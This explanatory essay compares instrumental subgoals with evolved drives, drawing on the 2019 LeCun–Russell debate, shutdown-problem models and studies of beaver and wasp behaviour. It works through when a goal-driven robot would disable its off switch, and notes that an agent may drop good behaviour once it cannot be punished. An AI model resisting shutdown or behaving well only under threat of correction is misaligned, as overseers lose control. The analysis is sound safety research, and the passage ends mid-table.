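# Are planned instrumental subgoals more context-sensitive than drives installed by selection?

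## The claim, the reply and what would count as context-sensitive

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying alive and gathering resources. An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. Researchers who worry about advanced AI rely on the thesis to argue that a capable machine could seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Some critics accept that a machine could reason its way to seeking power, but reply that this kind of power-seeking is weaker than the drives evolution built into animals and ends when it stops being useful.

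*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a public Facebook thread from September 2019 in which the two sides argued. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote of a coffee-fetching robot: "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." He later made the general claim: "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives."

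### The exchange of September 2019

The thread began under a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), an opinion piece by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. The piece argues from biology that intelligence, an ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, no more supplies a wish to dominate than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. People tend to conflate intelligence with the wish to dominate because intelligence was also a route to social dominance among our primate ancestors. AI systems never went through natural selection, so the piece concludes that they had no need to evolve a survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

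That inference has a gap. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence, pointed out that if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that nothing else can. Elliot Olds, a commenter in the thread, gave the obvious example of another source. He argued that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown, because it could not earn money once shut down.

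Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, supported Olds with a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that the optimal solution includes pressing the button, although the designer put in no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

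Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who moderated the discussion, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun gave five answers, starting with the remark about the coffee. The others were that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, that designers could add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared, that physics leaves even a superintelligent machine open to attack, and that a specialised second machine could defeat a rogue one. Only the coffee remark is about how an instrumental goal behaves. The other four concern what people would do about a machine that had one, and they could all be true even if the machine's subgoals persisted regardless of context.

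Zador added that attacking humans would be a poor plan, since humans would retaliate. Russell replied that the behaviour in his model owed nothing to built-in emotions, so pointing out that nobody need build them in did not answer him. LeCun then compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and added his sentence about "much weaker drives", offering the orangutan's lack of domineering behaviour as evidence. Nobody in the thread answered that sentence directly. The argument moved on to safeguards, and Bengio summed up by saying that everything came down to whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. Bengio and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that they expect AI systems to develop self-preservation goals chiefly because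 such goals are useful for achieving almost any other.

### Means, ends and drives

LeCun's neglected sentence distinguishes two things that people ordinarily call "wanting". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as when someone eats chocolate just for the enjoyment. A planned subgoal is something an agent pursues only because it currently reasons that doing so will help with a final goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a person who wants chocolate from the supermarket and pockets the car keys, then takes them out again after hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as a shortcut in planning, which a planner should discard wherever the means no longer leads to the end. He is among the best-known pessimists about AI, but he readily grants the optimists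 this point.

A selected drive is a disposition to pursue something, and it exists because it made its bearers more successful in past environments. A sweet tooth, for example, helped people find calories when food was scarce, and it still leads well-fed people to eat a second dessert.

The chocolate eater shows that these categories can overlap. A liking for sweet food is a selected drive by its origin and a final goal by its place in the person's reasoning, since the person wants the taste for itself. LeCun's "hardwired objectives" are also both, at least in animals. His contrast is really between wants that an agent derives and wants that come ready-made, and a ready-made want may still respond to circumstances, as hunger does when it fades after a meal.

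Resources are means, such as money, energy, computing power or territory, that are useful for many ends. The same banknote can buy chocolate or a train ticket. Power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. A person who learns to drive gains a little power because they can reach more places. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most proposed convergent subgoals as forms of power or contributions to it. Money and information let an agent do more, and an agent must survive to do anything.

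The usual definition of instrumental convergence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a subgoal convergent if attaining it raises the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's everyday example is that people with little else in common file tax returns, because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most things they might want.

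Bostrom chose that example to object to the word "drives", which Steve Omohundro, whose papers opened the subject, had used for convergent subgoals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro called some of them analogous to human drives in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and extended the comparison to animals in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). To Bostrom, the word suggests a felt tug that willpower only sometimes resists, and nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax return. Both terms are still in use. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that self-protection is a "drive" in Omohundro's work and a convergent instrumental value in Bostrom's.

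The word "drive" matters beyond its connotations because it hides the conditions under which the seeking would stop. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, restated each drive as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. In this version, the reason for seeking disappears as soon as either condition fails. The 2007 definition, with its "unless", makes seeking the default, so something else has to intervene to stop it. Omohundro also answered critics who thought the argument held only for evolved systems. He wrote that it covers anything that is trying to accomplish something, and his examples include companies, insect hives and bacteria. That reply broadens the argument but loses the distinction between planned subgoals and drives installed by selection, since a bacterium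 moving towards sugar has not worked out that sugar serves its ends.

The distinction between selected drives and planned subgoals does not line up neatly with the one between animals and machines. LeCun remarked in the thread that the AI systems of 2019 were not autonomous, because their makers trained them in advance on an objective and they then carried out the task without regard to that objective. A tendency left by such training is more like a selected drive than a planned subgoal, although it did not come from animal evolution. Systems that plan have since become common. Tarsney describes language agents, in which a user states an objective in plain words, a language model draws up a plan, and the system carries out the plan and updates it in response to feedback. Such a system could have both tendencies left by training and subgoals that it plans.

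### Stopping, shrinking and starting

Context-sensitivity is how closely an agent's pursuit of something tracks the current benefit of pursuing it. It has three parts: whether the agent stops when the benefit disappears, whether it pursues the thing less when doing so takes more effort or risk, and whether it starts when pursuit becomes beneficial where it wasn't before. An agent could do well on one part and badly on another.

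In his coffee remark, LeCun predicts that once the robot has delivered the coffee, anyone should be able to switch it off without a struggle. A fair test of this must ensure that the agent knows the payoff is gone. With the radio off, Yudkowsky's shopper would have driven to the supermarket without knowing this, and nobody would call the trip a compulsion. As Yudkowsky observes, instrumental value depends on what the agent believes about the facts, so a planner can only follow the payoff it expects.

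A subgoal's net payoff shrinks when the subgoal is still useful but pursuing it takes more effort or brings more risk. A context-sensitive agent then pursues it less or looks for another way to get the same benefit. Zador's warning about retaliation concerns this kind of risk. In a milder example from Bostrom, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may not bother to acquire more knowledge of its own if learning takes time and effort.

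LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are "weaker" is separate from the question of whether they shrink when the context changes. Thirst can be overwhelming, yet a few glasses of water end it. Reaching for the light switch takes hardly any motivation, yet people still do it during a power cut. Planned subgoals could therefore be weak and still fail to stop on time, or strong and stop at once.

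Optimists pay the least attention to how subgoals start, which is where good tracking looks least reassuring. Russell's robot has no survival instinct, yet the errand of fetching coffee is enough to give it a reason to protect itself. Bostrom describes a larger version, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi and which behaves well because cooperating with humans gets it more digits. If it ever came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct would change immediately. This planner is dangerous because it follows its payoff so well, whereas a creature with fixed, inherited responses might have missed the opportunity.

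Whether evolved creatures are so fixed is disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that humans and other organisms have no single utility function, and that this apparent untidiness lets them exploit opportunities and evade dangers that no intelligence could have foreseen. It objects that instrumental-convergence scenarios treat an agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal, and it predicts that truly intelligent AI will be as flexible and opportunistic as organisms are. If that is right, selection can produce agents that are good at starting a behaviour when the situation calls for it, and the optimists are wrong to describe evolved drives as blind instinct.

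Any comparison also needs an agreed measure of payoff. For a planned subgoal, the natural measure is progress towards the agent's final goal. A selected drive could be measured by how well it serves what the animal wants now or by how well it serves survival and reproduction, which selection once rewarded. Eating a second dessert does well on current wants and badly on survival and reproduction. Scoring planners by their own goals and animals by reproductive success therefore favours planners before any evidence is considered.

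### Two questions in one

LeCun and Russell could both have been right, because their exchange mixed two questions: which mechanism tracks payoffs better, and how often the payoff is absent.

Some simple arithmetic pulls them apart. Let *p* be the share of situations in which seeking resources would help the agent, *h* the chance that it seeks when seeking helps, and *f* the chance that it seeks when seeking does not help. Over all situations the agent then seeks at the rate

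*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

A perfect planner has *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, so it seeks resources at rate *p*. A completely blind drive has *h* = *f* = 1 and always seeks them, so the two rates differ by 1 − *p*. If seeking is useful in one situation out of ten, the planner leaves resources alone in the other nine, and LeCun's contrast matters a great deal. If seeking is useful in 99 situations out of 100, the planner seeks in 99 and the blind drive in all 100, so the two would affect anyone in the way almost identically. An optimist can therefore be right that planned subgoals are more context-sensitive but wrong that this makes resource-seeking much rarer.

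The mechanism fixes *h* and *f*, but *p* depends on the agent's goals, surroundings and horizon, which is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. Turner's main complaint about the 2019 debate was close to this. He wrote in his review that the disputants should have been arguing about the probability that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and their beliefs about the agent's possible objectives, or else about the probability that an agent learns to seek power.

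The thread's examples suggest different values of *p*. LeCun's robot finishes its errand in minutes, whereas Olds's stock trader never reaches a point where it has made as much money as possible. Omohundro thought most goals resemble the trader's, because most require physical and computational resources, and having more resources usually allows a better result. He allowed for exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but regarded them as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

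Even the coffee errand may not end as cleanly as LeCun supposed. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility keeps checking unless another available action is worth more. A coffee robot that was slightly unsure it had made its delivery would do the same. The argument requires that using the extra resources doesn't sacrifice anything the agent values, a condition Bostrom states himself. He adds that expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to acquire resources, or whose rivals have already claimed them.

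Using an abstract model of choice, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it predicts much. Ranking an agent's options by how much power they give often requires already knowing a good deal about its final goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

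## How a planner takes up a subgoal and drops it

A planner chooses a subgoal by calculation, so anyone who knows the calculation can work out when the pursuit will start, shrink and stop. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a simple version. The planner has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility for each outcome (a number for how good it is) and a probability for each outcome given each action. It calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability given that action, then adding up the products. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.

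In Yudkowsky's example, a planner's sister has pneumonia. The planner assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the planner gives her penicillin. Penicillin has no utility of its own and matters only because it affects her chance of survival. If the planner came to believe that it would kill her, they would work just as hard to keep it away from her.

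A planner uses subgoals because it could never compare every possible sequence of steps. It saves effort by looking for an intermediate state that usually leads to the goal, however it reaches that state, and then planning how to get there. Yudkowsky's chocolate shopper needs the keys only to get into the car, the car only to drive, and the drive only to reach the supermarket. Once the shopper learns that the chocolate there is gone, all these subgoals are dropped at once, because each was useful only for reaching the next. The shopper still wants chocolate and orders a chocolate pizza instead. A planner that stops seeking one resource may therefore start seeking another a moment later.

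### The acquisition rule

Applied to a resource, the reasoning runs as follows. The planner predicts how well its final goal will go if it has the resource, and how well it will go without. It takes the difference, subtracts the cost of getting the resource, and acts if anything is left over. When circumstances change, it does the sum again. In short, it acquires the resource only if

value with the resource − value without it > cost.

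Each value is the expected utility of the best plan available in that case. The cost is in the same units and includes whatever else the planner could have done for its final goal with the same time, energy and risk. In the pneumonia example the difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so penicillin is worth getting unless the cost exceeds 0.6 of the value the planner places on its sister's life. If another treatment raised her chances without penicillin to 0.85, the difference would fall to 0.05, and penicillin would not be worth getting if the cost exceeded 0.05 of that value.

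Under this rule, a planner deciding about a single item either gets it or doesn't. A planner choosing an amount keeps acquiring units as long as the next one adds more than the planner must give up to get it. The amount it acquires therefore shrinks gradually as it has to give up more for each unit.

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) built a formal theory of intention by specifying when an agent can drop its goals. A well-designed agent should drop a subgoal when it has achieved or given up the goal that the subgoal serves, or when that goal has become impossible. Under the acquisition rule, the agent also drops the subgoal in all three cases, because having the resource no longer makes any difference to the goal.

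### One coffee

Suppose Russell's coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering one coffee and nothing for anything else. Let *p* now stand for the chance that someone switches it off on the way, and *c* for the reward it loses by disabling the switch. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver, and its reward is 1 − *c*. The robot therefore disables the switch if *p* exceeds *c*. With a 5% chance of shutdown, it will do so if it loses 0.01 of reward but not if it loses 0.10.

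Pressing Russell's button has no downside for the robot, so he could say in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that any chance of shutdown, however small, was enough reason to press it. Zador's warning about human retaliation implies that *c* is large. He also pointed out that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The rule favours Russell here, because a planner picks the working protection with the lowest *c*. If violence has a high *c*, the robot will choose another method, and it will leave the switch alone only if every method's *c* is greater than the value of the protection.

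*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a more general result that does not require the agent to maximise expected utility. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it, and these actions change only the probability of a press. If the agent's preferences and foresight meet six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. One of the conditions is that the agent does not care about the tampering itself.

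Let *R* be the value of everything the robot still expects to achieve. The robot disables the switch if *p* × *R* exceeds *c*. On the way to the table *R* is 1. Once the coffee is there *R* is 0, so the robot leaves the switch alone if *c* is positive and is indifferent if *c* is zero. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reports the same indifference in a model where a robot can act at once, wait for a human's permission or switch itself off. When the action is worth zero, all three choices are worth the same.

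LeCun went further and told his readers, "You can turn it off." That doesn't follow if the robot disabled its switch while bringing the coffee. Repairing the switch would take effort and bring no more coffee, so the robot has no reason to do it. In Russell's version, where the button switches off the human, there may be nobody left to turn the robot off. The rule ends further pursuit of a subgoal but gives the agent no reason to undo what it has already done. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a definition of a "corrigible" agent, by Nate Soares and colleagues, that covers this case. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to switch it off, and it also tends to repair a shutdown button that breaks.

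### Coffee every morning

If the goal is instead a coffee every morning, with no last morning, today's delivery leaves all the later ones still to make. If today's coffee is worth 1 and the robot values each morning's coffee at 99% of the one before, the later coffees are worth 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + ... = 99. They will be worth 99 again after tomorrow's delivery and after a delivery ten years from now, so the remaining value never reaches zero.

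The table compares the two goals when there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off for good. The third row is for a robot that has delivered its single coffee but sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the delivery failed and that it could still fix the failure.

| Goal and moment | Remaining value, in coffees | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| One coffee, on the way | 1 | 0.05 |
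| One coffee, delivered | 0 | 0 |
| One coffee, delivered with slight doubt | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Coffee every morning, after any delivery | 99 | 4.95 |

LeCun is right about a single errand that is over, while Russell's argument holds for a single errand still under way and, with much more force, for a standing order at any time. Both robots track their payoffs perfectly, but only the one with the single errand ever has a reason to stop protecting itself. The third row also helps gauge Bostrom's worry about agents that keep checking their work. Lingering doubt does leave a reason for self-protection, but a tiny penalty outweighs it.

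The 99% in this example measures the robot's patience. At 90%, the later coffees would be worth only 9 and the robot would give up at most 0.45. Thornley proves a related theorem about agents that accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The more patient such an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence the shutdown button later. He adds that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its patience, so designers have a motive to keep it.

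Agent programmers distinguish achievement goals, which an agent drops once it has reached the desired state, from maintenance goals, which it keeps indefinitely. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover. Performing a particular experiment is an achievement goal, while keeping enough charge in the battery to get back to base is a maintenance goal. The rover monitors the charge and acts to restore it whenever it falls short. The charge is useful only as a means to other goals, so an instrumental goal can persist for as long as the agent has anything else to do.

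A general-purpose assistant combines the two kinds. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a 2019 forum post responding to the debate, contrasts the Javan Roomba, a simple device programmed to fetch coffee, with the Promethean Servant, which can carry out requests it wasn't trained for, from fetching coffee to finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The Servant's objective is to fulfil people's requests, and it derives the coffee errand from that objective. The errand ends when the coffee is delivered, but someone may always make another request. Whether the Servant then has anything left to protect depends on whether it cares about future requests or only the current one.

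### The human at the switch

The calculation so far treats a person reaching for the switch as a random hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the answer changes if the robot's final goal is whatever the human wants, the robot is unsure what that is, and it treats the human's decision as evidence of it.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −1, and the human knows which it is. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If it waits, the human will stop the plan in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.9. Disabling the switch would lower the expected value by 0.1 even if it took no effort, because the robot would lose the benefit of the human's judgement. This robot follows the acquisition rule just as closely as Russell's coffee robot does, and it has a reason to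 keep its off switch.

That reason weakens as the robot grows more certain of what the human wants, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot that is wrongly confident about what humans want would apply the same reasoning to an adult.

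Thorstad similarly argues that a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thorstad argues that an artificial agent should likewise change its mind when people ask it to shut down, because an urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If the agent also cares about respecting human preferences, ignoring the request is bad in itself, which violates Thornley's condition that tampering doesn't matter to the agent.

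Both arguments require the agent's final goals to include some concern for human interests. Russell's original robot cares only about coffee. From an urgent request to shut down, it would learn only that *p* has gone up, which would give it more reason to disable the switch. Thorstad accepts that his argument doesn't apply to an agent with no concern for people, but he thinks that those who expect such agents must defend the assumption. Thornley doubts that developers could train agents to have a dislike of tampering that is general and strong enough to rely on.

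### Cakes and restaurants

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025) that planned subgoals have a further advantage because, unlike final goals, they carry implicit constraints against damaging the agent's other subgoals.

They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker doesn't mind. But the baker first has to get cocoa powder, and if the oven melts just after that, the cake can't be baked. Fetching cocoa therefore comes with unstated conditions, such as leaving the oven intact and not smashing the eggs in the rush to the shop.

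In their second example, a chef wants only the long-term success of a restaurant, and baking the cake is now a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or break tools that could be needed for many different dishes. Other chefs are working in the same kitchen, so the chef also has a reason to be predictable, for instance by putting leftover eggs where the others will look for them.

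In Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant example, nearly every kitchen task requires clean plates, counter space and money. Someone whose final goal is a single cake might grab all of these at the start, which is the usual worry about resources. A chef who treats the cake as a subgoal will try to keep them available to colleagues, and may even clean a counter for someone else. Wentworth and Lorell think this behaviour resembles corrigibility. They suggest building an AI with no final goal, which would pursue everything as a good planner pursues its subgoals and would avoid interfering with the subgoals that most agents share.

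Max Harms, another corrigibility researcher, objected in the comments that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal. He argued that any two agents who know they share a goal will want to coordinate, whether or not their immediate tasks are instrumental. Harms predicted that an AI built around common subgoals alone would be fairly easy to make and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He saw no reason for it to respect agents with other final goals. Wentworth answered that the AI would build these only where doing so did not interfere with other subgoals, and would leave them readily available for others to use. Harms found the clarified idea interesting but still expected strict constraints either to fail or to paralyse the agent.

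Under the acquisition rule, damage to the baker's oven counts against a plan because the oven serves the same final goal as the cocoa. Damage to a stranger's plans counts only if the final goal gives the stranger some weight, or if the stranger can retaliate. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. One commenter similarly argued that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Wentworth and Lorell hope that strangers need many of the same resources, so that an agent that protected access to those resources would protect strangers as well. But if two agents with different final goals both need the last clean counter, knowing that it is useful to both gives neither a reason to let the other use it.

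The constraints in the restaurant are not absolute. Another commenter pointed out that a head chef may close the whole place for renovation, which stops the other chefs' work for a while but serves the restaurant in the long run. A better comparison, also from the comments, is with internal prices. A planner can charge each of its projects for the oven time and counter space it uses, and a project goes ahead if it is worth the charge. Wentworth liked this version and said he had not expected hard constraints anyway. On this reading, Wentworth and Lorell have identified a real form of context-sensitivity, in which a planner scales back a subgoal that gets in the way of its other projects. The planner has no similar reason to make room for anyone else's projects.

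### What the calculation takes for granted

A planner stops on time only if its model of the world is roughly right. A robot whose camera misses the cup on the table will go on protecting itself as though the errand were unfinished. A gap in the model can also keep a subgoal from ever starting. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't model the possibility of being switched off and so has no reason to prevent it. In the comments on *Fetch The Coffee!*, Turner accepted that Russell's argument assumes the robot's model of its surroundings includes the switch, the human and the button.

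The subgoal's drawbacks must also appear in the objective. Russell compared the problem to externalities, the damage that a system does to things its objective leaves out. A coal company that pays nothing for polluting the air has no reason to pollute less. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, but Russell thought it would be much harder to put a price on a machine's manipulation of what people believe and want. The opposite mistake is to count only one of the agent's goals. Thorstad observes that staying switched on may help with one goal and hurt another, so showing that it helps with the first does not establish that the agent will resist shutdown.

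LeCun's examples of safeguards show why it matters whether a penalty is part of an agent's objective or imposed from outside. He said in the debate that laws lead people to adopt instrumental subgoals, such as not stealing, to avoid punishment. If an agent drops planned subgoals when they stop being useful, it will drop this one once it is confident that nobody can punish it. LeCun's preferred remedy for machines avoids this problem by changing the objective directly. But if a machine behaves well only to avoid being corrected, its good behaviour is as context-sensitive as any other planned subgoal.

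Finally, the planner has to recalculate what the subgoal is worth. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a shortcut that sometimes breaks down. Someone who has decided to get into a car does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, because a sensible planner goes back to the reason for getting in. Recalculating takes time and effort, though, and a machine may not do it. If a coffee robot decides at the start to resist shutdown and never revisits the decision, it will still resist after the coffee has arrived. By LeCun's own account, the AI systems of 2019 carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. Nobody could rely on such systems to behave as he expected the coffee robot to, because they never recalculated what their subgoals were worth.

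## What selection installs: fixed responses and conditional ones

A planner drops a subgoal when it calculates that pursuing it further would gain nothing. An animal can start and stop a behaviour at the right time without calculating anything, because natural selection can tie the behaviour to a cue. Animals that respond usefully to the cue leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the response. An animal has to detect the cue, but it doesn't need to know what the response achieves.

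Some arithmetic shows which responses will spread. Let *q* be the share of occasions on which a cue comes with a real opportunity. Responding gains the animal *B* if the opportunity is real and wastes *C* if it isn't. Responding raises the animal's success on average if

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

If the cue is right nine times in ten, the response can spread even when a mistake does eight times as much harm as a success does good. These quantities are averages over past environments. If the world changes so that the cue is always wrong, an animal that has inherited the response still makes it, though each response now does harm *C* and no good. Selection may remove the response over later generations, but too late to help the animal alive now.

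Selection could in principle add a safeguard, such as a second look before acting. Suppose each check lowers fitness by *k* and prevents a loss of *C* when the cue is false. Selection then favors the check only if (1 − *q*) × *C* > *k*. If the cue is right 99 times in 100, a check that lowers fitness by more than a hundredth of *C* does more harm than good. Animals therefore tend to lack protection against errors that were rare in their ancestors' lives, and an experimenter can make those errors happen every time.

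### Beavers and the sound of water

In the 1960s, the biologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* recounts that when he released them into running water, they built dams with the same techniques their parents used, so they can't have learned the skill by watching. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that in still or very slow water, they buried themselves in the mud and built nothing. When Wilsson then played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they built over the speaker, even on dry concrete. He also gave them a clear pipe that silently drained water through their dam, along with a speaker playing the sound, and they ignored the leak they could see. Britannica (2024) reports that when he put speakers in various parts of a terrarium, the beavers covered the ones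 that played water sounds.

In a stream, the sound of running water usually comes from where water is escaping, so a beaver that piles mud and sticks on the source of the sound also plugs the leak. When the loudspeaker played the sound away from any leak, the beavers built uselessly on dry concrete and did not block the silent pipe, even though water was escaping through it.

Wild beavers are less likely to build dams in response to sound alone. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, followed beavers reintroduced to two lake districts in northern Poland. They built 27 dams at 17 sites, and he could hear the natural flow at only one of those sites. Along the Krutynia river he found many places where water ran noisily over branches and other obstacles, but no dams. The river there was already more than a metre deep, with plenty of willow on its banks, so a dam would have added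 little. The review *Beaver* similarly reports that beavers normally build dams where the water is less than 0.7 metres deep and may not give them enough room or safety.

Żurowski judged by ear which sites were silent, and beavers may hear trickles that people miss. This may weaken the evidence from the quiet sites, but not from the noisy river, where he heard the water and the beavers still didn't build. He suggests that for a wild family the sound chiefly signals damage to an existing dam. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, separated flowing water from its sound for one young captive beaver, and the animal avoided the sound. Żurowski adds that it fled to another den and never built in response. One beaver is weak evidence, but together with the Polish sites it suggests that the loudspeaker story is incomplete and that, although sound can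 trigger building, whether it does also depends on other conditions.

A conditional strategy is an inherited rule that produces different behaviour under different cues. The Polish beavers seem to follow one when building lodges. Of the 47 sites where they eventually built a lodge, they began at once at 23. At the others they waited, in a few cases for between three and eight years. One beaver lived alone in shallow burrows for six years until another joined it. Żurowski recorded the voices of four kits the following May, and the beavers built a lodge that autumn. They started building once they had young to protect, which made a solid shelter more useful.

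### The wasp at her burrow

A female digger wasp stings a cricket to paralyse it, leaves it at the mouth of her burrow, goes in for a moment, then comes out and drags the cricket inside as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again. In the version cognitive scientists tell, she will repeat this for ever if the person keeps moving the cricket. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp genus *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story in his books for 30 years.

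Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that evidence against it had been left out. Hofstadter and Dennett took it from an engineer named Wooldridge, who published it in 1963. His likely source was a 1931 book by H. G. Wells and two co-authors, which also describes, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that broke out of the loop, but Wooldridge omitted that wasp. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test, had already reported in 1879 that wasps in one colony of the same species soon stopped repeating the routine, but he set them aside as a gifted minority.

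Other naturalists, including the Americans George and Elizabeth Peckham and, later, the biologists Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann, repeated the test with other wasps. The table gives their results as Keijzer reports them.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | 40 repeats, until Fabre gave up |
| Fabre, another colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | 2 or 3 repeats, then straight in |
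| The Peckhams | *Sphex ichneumonea* (one wasp) | 4, 4 and 7 repeats on different days, then straight in |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then straight in |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann | *Sphex ichneumoneus* (31 wasps) | 12 wasps repeated all 15 times, 10 broke the loop |

Of Brockmann's remaining nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four failed to finish for other reasons. Her study, the largest in the table, supports neither extreme. Keijzer is right that digger wasps don't generally get stuck in an endless loop, but 12 of her 31 wasps went back into an empty burrow 15 times in a row.

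Going back in may also be useful to the wasp. Brockmann pointed out that prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in the wrong way, so repositioning it and going in again is probably an adaptation. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip underground to turn round, and a wasp that skips it has to learn to turn at the entrance. On a steep sandy slope, he also watched a wasp whose caterpillar kept sliding away, much as if an experimenter had moved it. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

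Baerends found rigid and flexible behaviour in the same species. His wasps looked after several nests at once and inspected each one before bringing more food. By swapping the contents of artificial plaster nests, he showed that a single inspection set how many caterpillars a wasp would bring, sometimes into the following day. The wasps adjusted closely to the size of the larva and the food it had left, but slowly, if at all, to a caterpillar that kept moving away from the nest entrance. Calling a whole animal blind or flexible is therefore not very informative, because it can track the payoff of one behaviour but not another.

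### When a territory is worth defending

Territory is one of the resources in the argument about AI, and biologists have studied in detail when animals defend it. Their central idea, economic defendability, is that an animal will defend a food supply only while it gains more than it loses by keeping others out. This rule has the same form as the planner's acquisition rule, but it comes from selection, and a nectar-feeding bird needs only to respond to cues such as how full the flowers are.

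A hypothetical nectar-feeding bird needs six hours of feeding a day if each flower holds one unit of nectar, three hours if each holds two, and so on. Defending a patch leaves more nectar in each flower because rivals take less, but chasing them away uses as much energy as the bird would save by feeding for 45 minutes less.

| Nectar per flower, undefended | Nectar per flower, defended | Feeding time, undefended | Feeding time, defended | Best choice |
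|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 30 hours | 15 hours | Leave, since no day is long enough |
| 1 | 2 | 6 hours | 3 hours | Defend |
| 2 | 3 | 3 hours | 2 hours | Defend |
| 3 | 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | Share |

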